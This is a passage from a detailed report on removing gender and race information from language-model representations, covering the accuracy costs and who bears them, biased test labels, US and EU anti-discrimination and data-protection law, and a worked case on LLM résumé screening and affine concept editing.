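| Word counts, INLP | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed word vectors, INLP | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT, INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
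| BERT, LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| BERT, LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

INLP lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on BERT representations, which means about 5,600 more mistakes on the 98,344 test biographies. With word counts, it raised accuracy, possibly because the original classifier had overfitted to gendered words.

Refitting the profession classifier after LEACE recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap. The *LEACE* paper gives no cause. The most likely explanation is that LEACE equalises only the overall averages, so the vectors of women and men in the same profession still differ. The first classifier had apparently learned its weights before the edit, and they were not suited to using the remaining differences. Refitting optimised the weights for accuracy on the edited vectors, and they again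 depended partly on gender.

INLP also retrains the classifier on the edited vectors, so the fair comparison is with the last row of the table. In that comparison, LEACE loses less accuracy than INLP but reduces the gap much less, which is unsurprising because this version of INLP worked within professions. Anyone who retrains a classifier after erasure should then measure the gap again.

### What nonlinear erasure costs now

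These results date from 2020 and 2023 and concern only linear predictors of gender. Hiding gender from neural networks as well used to reduce accuracy on profession far more. Saillenfest and Lemberger re-ran KRaM, a nonlinear method from 2023, on BERT's vectors. It reduced a neural network's accuracy on gender to 56.4%, close to guessing, but accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 51.4%. Their own method kept accuracy on profession at 65.5% with about the same level of erasure. In October 2026, Simai and colleagues kept it at about 74%. The probes differed between papers, so the comparison is approximate, but the improvement is large. Removing nearly all recoverable gender information now lowers accuracy on profession with BERT about as much as INLP's linear removal did in 2020.

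Simai and colleagues also tested three other models. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Vectors | Accuracy on profession, unedited | Accuracy on gender after erasure | Accuracy on profession, Simai's method | Accuracy on profession, Akbari's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | – | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 84.8% | about 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
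| LLaMA | 83.4% | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The small loss on LLaMA is partly due to weaker erasure. The DeepSeek figures for Akbari's method are also less favourable than the "mild" loss Akbari and colleagues report for the version guided by profession labels. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration of every method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

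The loss of accuracy depends as much on the task as on the method. On tweets balanced by race and sentiment, KRaM reduced the TPR gap from 0.150 to 0.066 and lost 1.9 points of accuracy, compared with about 28 points on the biographies. Simai and colleagues reached a gap of about 0.04 on tweets with roughly 70% accuracy on sentiment, while Akbari's method, without sentiment labels, barely reached 60%.

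### Whose accuracy is lost

A TPR gap can close because the model serves one group better or because it serves the other worse. The surgeon classifier described earlier recognised 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women. Among 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, there are two simple ways to close the gap:

| | Women found | Men found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 80 | 606 | 686 |
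| Women's rate rises to 71% | 104 | 606 | 710 |
| Men's rate falls to 54.5% | 80 | 465 | 545 |

Both changes reduce the gap to zero. The second is levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

The tweet experiment seems to involve a good deal of it. Its published figures are overall accuracies and gaps, but they are enough to estimate the rate for each group. Assume again that the test tweets had the same skew, and that the classifier did as well on sad tweets as on happy ones, with the dialects reversed. If h is the share of happy African-American English tweets that it recognised, then at a skew of 0.8

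0.8h + 0.2(h − 0.45) = 0.84,

which gives h = 0.93. The rate for happy tweets in standard English is 0.45 lower, or 0.48. The same calculation for the other rows gives these estimates:

| Skew | Happy, African-American English: before → after | Happy, standard English: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% → 83% | 67% → 67% |
| 0.6 | 90% → 83% | 61% → 61% |
| 0.7 | 92% → 73% | 54% → 49% |
| 0.8 | 93% → 70% | 48% → 55% |

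At a skew of 0.8, the gap narrowed by 30 points, but 23 of those points came from the classifier recognising fewer of the tweets it had handled well. At 0.7, the gap narrowed by 14 points, but both groups ended up worse off.

Whether levelling down helps anyone depends on the decision being made. If a recruiter has 20 interviews to give, identifying fewer male surgeons can leave places for women. In diagnosis, missing a disease more often in one group doesn't help the other. In the chest X-ray experiment, LEACE made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients who already had a chest tube, which leaves those patients worse off unless the added privacy is worth it to them.

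Some gaps between groups exist because the data are less informative about one of them. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that when qualified and unqualified people are harder to tell apart in one group, equalising the rate at which a classifier rejects qualified people lowers the best achievable accuracy for at least one group. They measure how well the two can be told apart with Chernoff information, which they use to approximate the lowest possible error rate.

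Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 1 in every group and half of each group is qualified. Qualified men average 4 and unqualified men 1, while qualified women average 3 and unqualified women 1. With the best cut-off for each gender, the model misses 7% of the qualified men and 16% of the qualified women, and these are also its overall error rates. An employer can equalise the misses in two ways:

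- Lowering the women's cut-off until only 7% of qualified women miss out raises the error rate among women from 16% to 19%, because more unqualified women pass.
- Raising the men's cut-off until 16% of qualified men miss out raises the error rate among men from 7% to 9%. No woman gains directly.

If the test separated women as well as it separates men, both groups would have an error rate of 7% and this choice would not arise. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting more features improves the separation. Erasure can't improve it because erasure only removes information.

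### When the test labels are wrong

Every accuracy loss so far was measured as if the test labels were correct. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) object in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers acknowledge biased labels when they design fair models but forget about them when they evaluate those models. A model that corrects a bias then gets a lower accuracy score because it disagrees with the biased labels.

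Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified, but the records wrongly list 20 of the qualified women as unqualified. One model reproduces the records exactly, and another selects everyone who is actually qualified.

| Model | Women selected | Men selected | Accuracy by the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 30 | 50 | 100% | 90% |
| Selects the qualified | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |

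Parity appears to lower accuracy by ten points when measured against the records, but it actually raises accuracy by ten points. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the two groups' combined error is also an artefact of the records here, because it is 20 points using the recorded base rates but zero using the true ones.

Wick and colleagues varied the amount and type of bias and found that fairness can often improve accuracy when the evaluation accounts for that bias. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper noted that all the experiments used synthetic data, and saw a critical limitation in the proposed training method's need for unlabeled data that are already fair. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these results and warns against treating all bias alike. In its experiments, every fairness method except the one trained partly on unlabeled data failed under selection bias, where some people are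 missing from the records.

*ABCFair* (2024) provides better evidence by comparing fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. The models learned from the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against those labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the unbiased labels.

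Dutta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that the labels are correct and that the bias lies in the features, such as a test that measures one group's ability less reliably. They then prove that for any fair classifier that looks less than optimal on biased data, there is some ideal population in which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. This proves only that such a population exists, so an employer would still need evidence that the real applicants resemble it.

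How much of a measured accuracy loss is real therefore depends on how accurate the labels are. In the biographies, the profession label comes from the opening sentence, and a person described there as a nurse almost certainly is one, so the loss in those experiments is mostly real. When the labels are managers' ratings or past hiring decisions, a measured loss of several points could actually be a gain in accuracy, and the blind relabeling described in the previous section is the way to find out.

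### Choosing a point on the curve

The table shows the results of Saillenfest and Lemberger's method as the user keeps fewer of BERT's dimensions. The parity gap is summed over all 28 professions.

| Dimensions kept | Accuracy | TPR gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| 350 | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 |

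They suggest two ways to choose. One is to set a limit on how well a probe may recover gender, then keep as many dimensions as that limit allows. The other is to plot erasure against usefulness and look for the point where further erasure gains little.

Going from 350 dimensions to 250 lowers accuracy by 2.6 points and slightly improves parity, but it doesn't narrow the TPR gap, so someone who cares about that gap should stop at 350. Going on to 50 dimensions lowers accuracy by another 16 points and leaves a classifier that is wrong almost half the time, which is hard to justify by either measure.

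A plot can rule out bad choices like these, but it can't show that narrowing the gap from 0.156 to 0.104 is worth losing 6.8 points of accuracy. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise researchers for leaving the moral assumptions behind such plots unstated, including the assumption that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed. The plots also count every lost point of accuracy equally, regardless of who is affected by the errors and how.

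To justify a choice, a developer should convert the curve into numbers of people affected. A loss of 6.8 points means 68 more mistakes per 1,000 biographies. The developer should report how many of those mistakes concern women and how many concern men, in which professions, and whether the people affected miss an opportunity or receive one by mistake. The developer should also explain how they checked the labels and whether better data could narrow the gap with less loss of accuracy.

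It helps to set limits for each group before seeing the results, because different limits lead to different decisions. In the estimates for happy tweets, the worse-served group's rate rose from 48% to 55% at a skew of 0.8, so a rule requiring that group to gain would allow the erasure there. The same rule would forbid it at 0.7, and a rule that no group may lose more than five points would forbid it at both skews.

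## What the law allows and who should decide

Even when an erasure is well justified, the edit may itself count as illegal discrimination, or the law may bar the organisation from holding the group labels it needs to fit the eraser.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on job discrimination, forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended the ban to some practices that are neutral on paper but exclude one group more than another, which is called disparate impact. Duke Power had required applicants to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants.

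Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
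3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. A model that selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men fails this rule, because 20% is two thirds of 30%.

Erasure can help an employer at the first step by narrowing such gaps. It can also help an applicant at the third step, because a version of the model with gender erased is a possible alternative. The parties would then dispute whether that version is "equally effective", so the accuracy losses described in the previous section could become evidence in court, along with any doubts about the labels used to measure them.

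Disparate treatment is a harder question because, although an erased model relies less on gender, the employer needed gender labels to build it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case. But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Fitting an eraser before anyone applies resembles designing a test, while fitting one after seeing who would be hired looks more like discarding the results.

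The 1991 law also forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race or sex. In the earlier hiring example, a pronoun in the vector led LEACE to put a woman 6 points ahead of a man with the same record. The program never looked up anyone's recorded gender, but the man could reasonably argue that it had adjusted his score because of his sex.

### The federal retreat since 2025

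On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. According to *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift orders already won.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its disparate-impact rules are unconstitutional. The Office says an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. It also says an applicant who proposes an alternative must prove that it works equally well, and loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". An applicant who proposed an eraser that lowers measured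 accuracy by five points would probably lose.

The Office also argues that a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and cites a court decision that applied similar reasoning to sex. On this view, the law could treat two employers differently for using the same eraser if one wants scores that don't depend on gender and the other wants to hire more women. Global erasure is also harder to defend on this view than task-conditional erasure, because global erasure is designed to make the groups' average scores equal.

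In July 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and it plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines as well, according to the law firm Ogletree. In December it voted 2–1 to stop collecting data from employers on workers' race and sex, Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Former officials had objected that employers would lose early warnings of discrimination, according to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. Reed Smith's *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements* explains that the July proposal to end the reporting requirement removed only the duty to report and the related record-keeping. It therefore did not stop employers from collecting the data for their own use.

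The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a private case about hiring software, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a disparate-impact claim could proceed against the software's supplier, not only against the employers who used it.

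Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement, signed in May 2026, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law relies instead on disclosure, the correction of wrong data and, in some cases, human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. New laws also took effect in Illinois and Texas in January 2026. The Illinois law covers AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers, and forbids employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. The Texas law requires intent to discriminate, which disparate impact alone does not prove.

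### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union's equality directives make a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation, on a ground such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

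Accuracy is generally no defence to direct discrimination. EU law once let insurers charge women and men different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exemption in the 2011 *Test-Achats* case. A correlation can therefore be unlawful to use even when it holds in the population where a company applies it.

Accuracy matters more in cases of indirect discrimination. If an employer could have erased gender with little loss of accuracy, the employer will find it harder to show that the unedited model was necessary. An employer might succeed if erasure would have made the model much worse at finding qualified people.

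### When European organisations may use group labels

EU data-protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender, as the list in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* shows. An employer can therefore process gender labels under the ordinary rules, but needs a specific legal basis to process race labels.

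Article 4a of the European Union's AI Act allows organisations to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the article in July 2026. The earlier provision covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the new one also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

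All six of these conditions apply:

| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for an eraser |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The employer must explain why, for example, invented résumés would not represent its applicants |
| Limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security such as pseudonymisation | Race labels stay apart from names and from the hiring system |
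| Strict, documented control of access | A log shows who used the labels to fit or test the eraser |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | A software supplier or outside auditor cannot receive the employer's labels |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later check may need new labels |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | These can go in the record of the decision |

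LEACE makes the ban on transfers easier to comply with. Its formula contains averages and matrices but no individual's label, so an employer could fit the eraser itself and give its supplier only the fitted formula. With very small groups, though, even an average might reveal something about a person.

The deletion rule causes more trouble, because checking whether the eraser still works on next year's applicants requires new labels. Article 4a also doesn't require organisations that use high-risk systems, or anyone involved with other AI, to look for bias, so an employer that would rather not know can choose not to collect the labels.

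### Fitting and checking without labels

Both legal systems can leave an organisation responsible for an outcome it cannot measure. Without data on the attribute, it can't fit an eraser or check whether one worked. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law. A similar problem arises in US lending, where federal rules have long barred most lenders from asking applicants their race, though they must ask mortgage applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel, arguing against the EEOC's guidelines, makes the related point that employers often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it.

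There are ways around the problem, but each has a cost:

- **Guessing race from names and addresses.** American lenders and regulators have done this, but the errors follow patterns that an eraser would learn. It may not avoid the European rules either, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly can count as sensitive.
- **Borrowing an eraser fitted elsewhere.** This needs no local labels, but the borrower can't tell whether it works on the local population.
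- **Asking for volunteers.** Suppose 2,000 people apply, 100 of them belong to a minority, and 30 of those agree to state their ethnicity. The margin of error on their selection rate could be as wide as 18 percentage points, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

A voluntary survey kept separate from the hiring process is usually the best of these. It records what people report about themselves, and an employer can combine several years of answers if the law allows keeping them that long.

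### Four candidates for the decision

Engineers know best what the software will do. They are more likely than a board of directors to notice that a program erases gender globally when the employer wanted it erased within each profession. But knowing how to compute a projection gives them no special insight into whether a career break should count against an applicant.

There are good reasons to make the organisation that uses the model responsible for the decision. It can be sued over the model, it knows its applicants, and it controls the alternatives, such as advertising more widely or collecting better data. But it also has an interest in choosing the cheapest answer, and the applicants it rejects can't vote out its managers.

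The people affected by a decision bear its mistakes, and they may notice harms that nobody else has thought to measure. For example, the non-binary people surveyed by Dev and colleagues raised concerns that could not be represented in a column with two genders. However, members of a group disagree with each other, and everyone whose chances change is affected, so a panel of women would leave out the men who lose interviews.

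A regulator can apply one rule to every employer, so a company that accepts some loss of accuracy isn't undercut by a rival that doesn't. It can also demand evidence that companies would rather keep private, and it answers to elected politicians. That accountability also makes its rules unstable, as the EEOC's reversal shows. A general rule also can't settle whether the word "widow" should keep its gender.

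The law should set the limits, because companies should not choose which rights their applicants have. Within those limits, a named manager at the organisation should decide, since someone has to answer for the result. The engineer should report what the method does and what each group loses from it. Affected people should be consulted before the organisation chooses the labels and the acceptable losses, and should get a written answer if it rejects their advice.

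### What happened when people took part

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food to community organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. A program then counted each model as a vote, so the participants' views directly determined how recipients were ranked. In a test on past donations, the program distributed food more fairly than the charity's staff had, and no less efficiently.

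Amsterdam gave people less power when it built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, as *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes. The first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often, so the developers reweighted the training data. A council that included welfare recipients objected to the whole project, but the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it because of these results.

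The American task force that recommended removing race from the kidney equation included two patients. Its recommendation became national practice, but it is impossible to tell from the published outcome how much the patients changed it. Together, the three cases suggest that it matters whether participants share in the decision or can only comment. The cases are too few and too different to show how often participation improves decisions.

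### A one-page record

Whoever decides should record the decision in a form that others can check. The example uses invented figures and concerns an imaginary recruitment agency in Dublin whose software suggests professions from online biographies.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute and labels | Gender, as stated by people in a voluntary survey. Women and men only, as too few others replied to fit a third group |
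| Legal basis for the labels | Ordinary data-protection rules, as gender is not a special category |
| Population | People in Ireland whose biographies the agency will search in 2027 |
| Why the correlation is spurious | Harm: the software overlooks female surgeons. We expect the correlation itself to persist |
| Method | Linear erasure within each profession |
| Exemptions | Pronouns stay in the copy used for writing to candidates. Auditors keep separate access to the survey |
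| Measured costs by group | Per 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women: the software finds 91 women instead of 80, and 564 men instead of 606 |
| Objections and replies | Two male surgeons objected to the loss. We accepted it for this year and will test a version with better data |
| Person responsible | The head of search, who can switch the eraser off |
| Review | December 1, 2027, or earlier if the agency enters another country |

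An agency that erased race would also need the written reasons that Article 4a requires. An American employer should expect a court to read its explanation of why the correlation is spurious, since the purpose stated there could help determine whether the erasure was lawful. The employer therefore has a reason to settle the purpose with a lawyer before fitting anything, but not to record a false one.

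## A worked case: language models that screen job applicants

Some employers now use language models to help decide which applicants to interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether race and gender affect such models' recommendations, and whether editing the models' internal vectors removes the effect.

### Identical résumés, different decisions

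The researchers took 120 real résumés from people in information technology and dropped nine very long ones. They made versions of each that differed only in details such as the name and pronouns, so that the applicant appeared to be a Black or white woman or man. They then asked eight models whether to interview each applicant. Four were commercial (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude) and four were open (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes).

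Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The others forbade favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them, asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, or explained equal opportunity at length. With a simple prompt and these warnings, the average racial gap in interview rates was under two percentage points in all four open models.

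Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

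The models' explanations gave no sign of this. Changing the name and pronouns reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, its reasoning described a career in military IT as transferable experience when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, but as lacking modern technology when the name was Todd Baker.

Because the versions of each résumé are otherwise identical, the gaps measure only the direct effect of race or gender on the decision. The setting still differed from real hiring, since the prompts contained no detailed job description and Gemma-3 27B accepted more than 70% of candidates even when told to accept the top 10%.

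### Affine concept editing

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models with a method called affine concept editing. They found the directions for race and gender using short scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, which a language model had written for an earlier study. For race, the method works as follows at each layer:

1. **Average.** Run the scenarios through the model and average its vectors separately for the two groups, giving r₁ and r₂.
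2. **Subtract and scale.** Take r₁ − r₂ and divide each number in it by that number's standard deviation, so that the most variable ones don't dominate. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it u.
3. **Find the midpoint.** Compute each group's average component along u, and let b be the value halfway between them.
4. **Move every vector to the midpoint.** Replace each vector v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

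Suppose each vector has two numbers that vary equally, and the group averages are (8, 6) and (4, 3). Then u is (0.8, 0.6), the group averages have components of 10 and 5 along u, and b is 7.5. An applicant with the vector (10, 5) has a component of 11. Changing that component to 7.5 gives the vector (7.2, 2.9), and setting it to zero gives (1.2, −1.6).

The difference matters because the model's later layers stay fixed, and they were trained with components of roughly 5 to 10. In early tests, setting the component to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Setting it to the midpoint is a less drastic change but may still do harm. *GKnow* (2026) warns that setting activations to their mean, like setting them to zero, can give a model inputs unlike any it received in training.

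Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found a similar contrast in Gemma 2B, a smaller model. Its hiring rates for four racial groups differed by up to 7.5 points. Replacing the race component of its vectors with the average over all groups reduced that gap to 1.5 points. Removing the component made the model reject every applicant, as did removing 500 random dimensions.

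Affine concept editing does not have LEACE's guarantee. Unless all the numbers vary equally, the scaling in step 2 turns u away from the difference between the group averages, so those averages can still differ after the edit.

### What the edit changed

The table shows interview rates with Meta's company description, calculated by averaging the published results over the four warnings.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
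|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

In all the tests, the remaining gaps were typically under one percentage point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages over the four warnings, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. With one warning, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate was still 5.4 percentage points higher for women than for men. An employer will use only one prompt, so it should test the prompt it plans to use.

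Editing closed the gap in different ways. Mistral accepted far fewer Black candidates than before and about as many white ones, while Gemma-3 12B accepted more of both. An employer who acted on the yes-or-no answers would therefore interview many more people after editing Gemma-3 12B and fewer after editing Mistral.

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure how much the edit degraded the models. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. This is good evidence that the edit leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. The study had no data on how well any applicant would have done the job, so it can't show whether the edited models choose better or worse employees.

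### Tests on other models

Later studies often find the same direction of bias, usually with smaller gaps. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used Karvonen and Marks's résumé dataset with job descriptions and seven models. It found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of Black and female candidates. The models rarely mentioned these biases in their reasoning. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences between groups, but it drew only 20 résumés from that dataset.

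Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Models from 2024 onwards favoured Black candidates by at most 3 points or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no detectable gap for race or gender. This suggests newer models can treat names more evenly, but the prompts did not describe company culture, the kind of detail that had produced the larger gaps.

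The training that teaches models to follow instructions and human preferences may explain why they favor women and Black candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after this training and found that it increased the advantages for both groups roughly fivefold.

Which group the models favour also depends on the country and the question. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 models tended to favour résumés with hobbies, languages and activities associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated applicants' salaries, and all five gave higher average estimates for men, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of that difference came from adjectives such as "decisive" that the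 researchers had added to the men's versions.

A gap can also reflect a model's sensitivity to small changes of any kind. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that changing a name often pushed a résumé out of the top five in a ranking, but that typos or different line breaks sometimes had comparable effects. An audit should therefore include swaps between two names from the same group as a baseline.

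These studies provide much more evidence about the bias than about affine editing. The evidence for the edit in hiring still comes mainly from four open models released by early 2025. An employer can't apply the edit to a commercial model whose supplier keeps the internal vectors private.

There are also reasons to retest an edit for each use. Nguyen and Tan found that their race component stopped working when they changed an applicant's profile from a paragraph to a bulleted list, with acceptance falling from about 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over from short scenarios to full résumés, perhaps because it changes only one direction per attribute at each layer instead of 500. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a different kind of edit, switching off selected features, reduced race and gender bias by about 10% each but increased education-related bias by 75.5%.

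### What a college reveals

Karvonen and Marks also removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students have been white. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each accepted candidates from the historically Black colleges at a rate 7.6 percentage points higher. After the edit, both models favoured candidates from Georgetown and Emory, Mistral by 1 point and Gemma-3 12B by 2.1.

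A college can signal race, prestige, region or the quality of someone's training, and Morehouse, a men's college, also signals gender. The design largely controls for region because Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta. Prestige probably doesn't explain the original gap, since Georgetown and Emory place higher in most national rankings. Prestige may even have hidden part of a larger response to race.

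An employer who holds that race should not affect interviews will count the part of the correlation that runs through race as spurious, even if it is stable. Prestige is harder to classify. It is relevant if graduates of higher-ranked colleges do better in this job than others with the same listed skills. If they don't, it is irrelevant and therefore spurious. Region is irrelevant to a job in Seattle unless the employer needs someone who already lives nearby.

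An edit built from explicit signals in unrelated scenarios also reduced the college gap, which is the best evidence that the models were responding to race. But names also carry information about class, so the direction may carry it too. Editing every layer could also make a model less sensitive to any small change in a résumé.

Swapping colleges of the same type would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model preferred Howard to Morehouse both before and after the edit, but no longer preferred either one to Georgetown or Emory. The edit would then have removed mainly race and kept some information about colleges. The published rates combine the two colleges of each type, so they can't be used for this test. The test also wouldn't show whether the lost information predicted job performance.

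### One employer's decisions

An imaginary hospital group in Ohio expects 2,000 applications for IT support jobs in 2027 and can interview 200 people. It runs an open model on its own servers. Experienced technicians have rated 2,000 of last year's applications as qualified or unqualified, without seeing names, pronouns or colleges. The hospital group's figures are invented.

The hospital assumes that next year's applicants will resemble last year's. It will check this after the first 500 applications and repeat its tests if the mix of experience or colleges has changed.

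Under a standard of fairness, applicants with the same qualifications should have the same chance of an interview, whatever their race or gender. The hospital calls correlations with race and gender spurious because using them harms the people turned away, so it doesn't need to predict that the correlations will disappear.

The hospital first deletes names and pronouns, which is easy to do and to check. Telling the model to ignore them would not have the same effect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such instructions made a model's answers less like those it gave when it couldn't see race and gender. Deletion alone is not enough, because applications still mention colleges, clubs and languages, and Tan and colleagues' models identified ethnicity and gender from such details almost perfectly. The hospital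 therefore also edits the vectors.

Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with white applicants and women with men. The hospital adds Hispanic and Asian applicants. It uses names to label perceived race in its tests and a voluntary survey to check actual outcomes. Four groups may require removing up to three directions, and the average of the four group means replaces the midpoint used for two groups.

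*Monocultural Biases* (2026) also tests for age, which an edit for race and gender is not designed to address. In its regressions for the trained versions of GLM 4 and Granite 4, being over 40 had coefficients of −0.13 and −0.10, compared with 0.03 and 0.01 for being Black.

The hospital collects requests for disability accommodations on a separate form that goes to the scheduling staff but not to the ranking model. The separation matters because Wang, Shen and Thaler found that models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones. Some résumés will still mention a disability, for example through an award, so the hospital tests the model on pairs of résumés with and without such a mention.

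**Acceptable loss of accuracy.** Of the 200 people the unedited model ranks highest, the technicians rated 180 as qualified. The hospital will accept an edited model if at least 176 of its top 200 are rated as qualified. The hospital ranks applicants by score because the edit can change how often a model outputs "yes".

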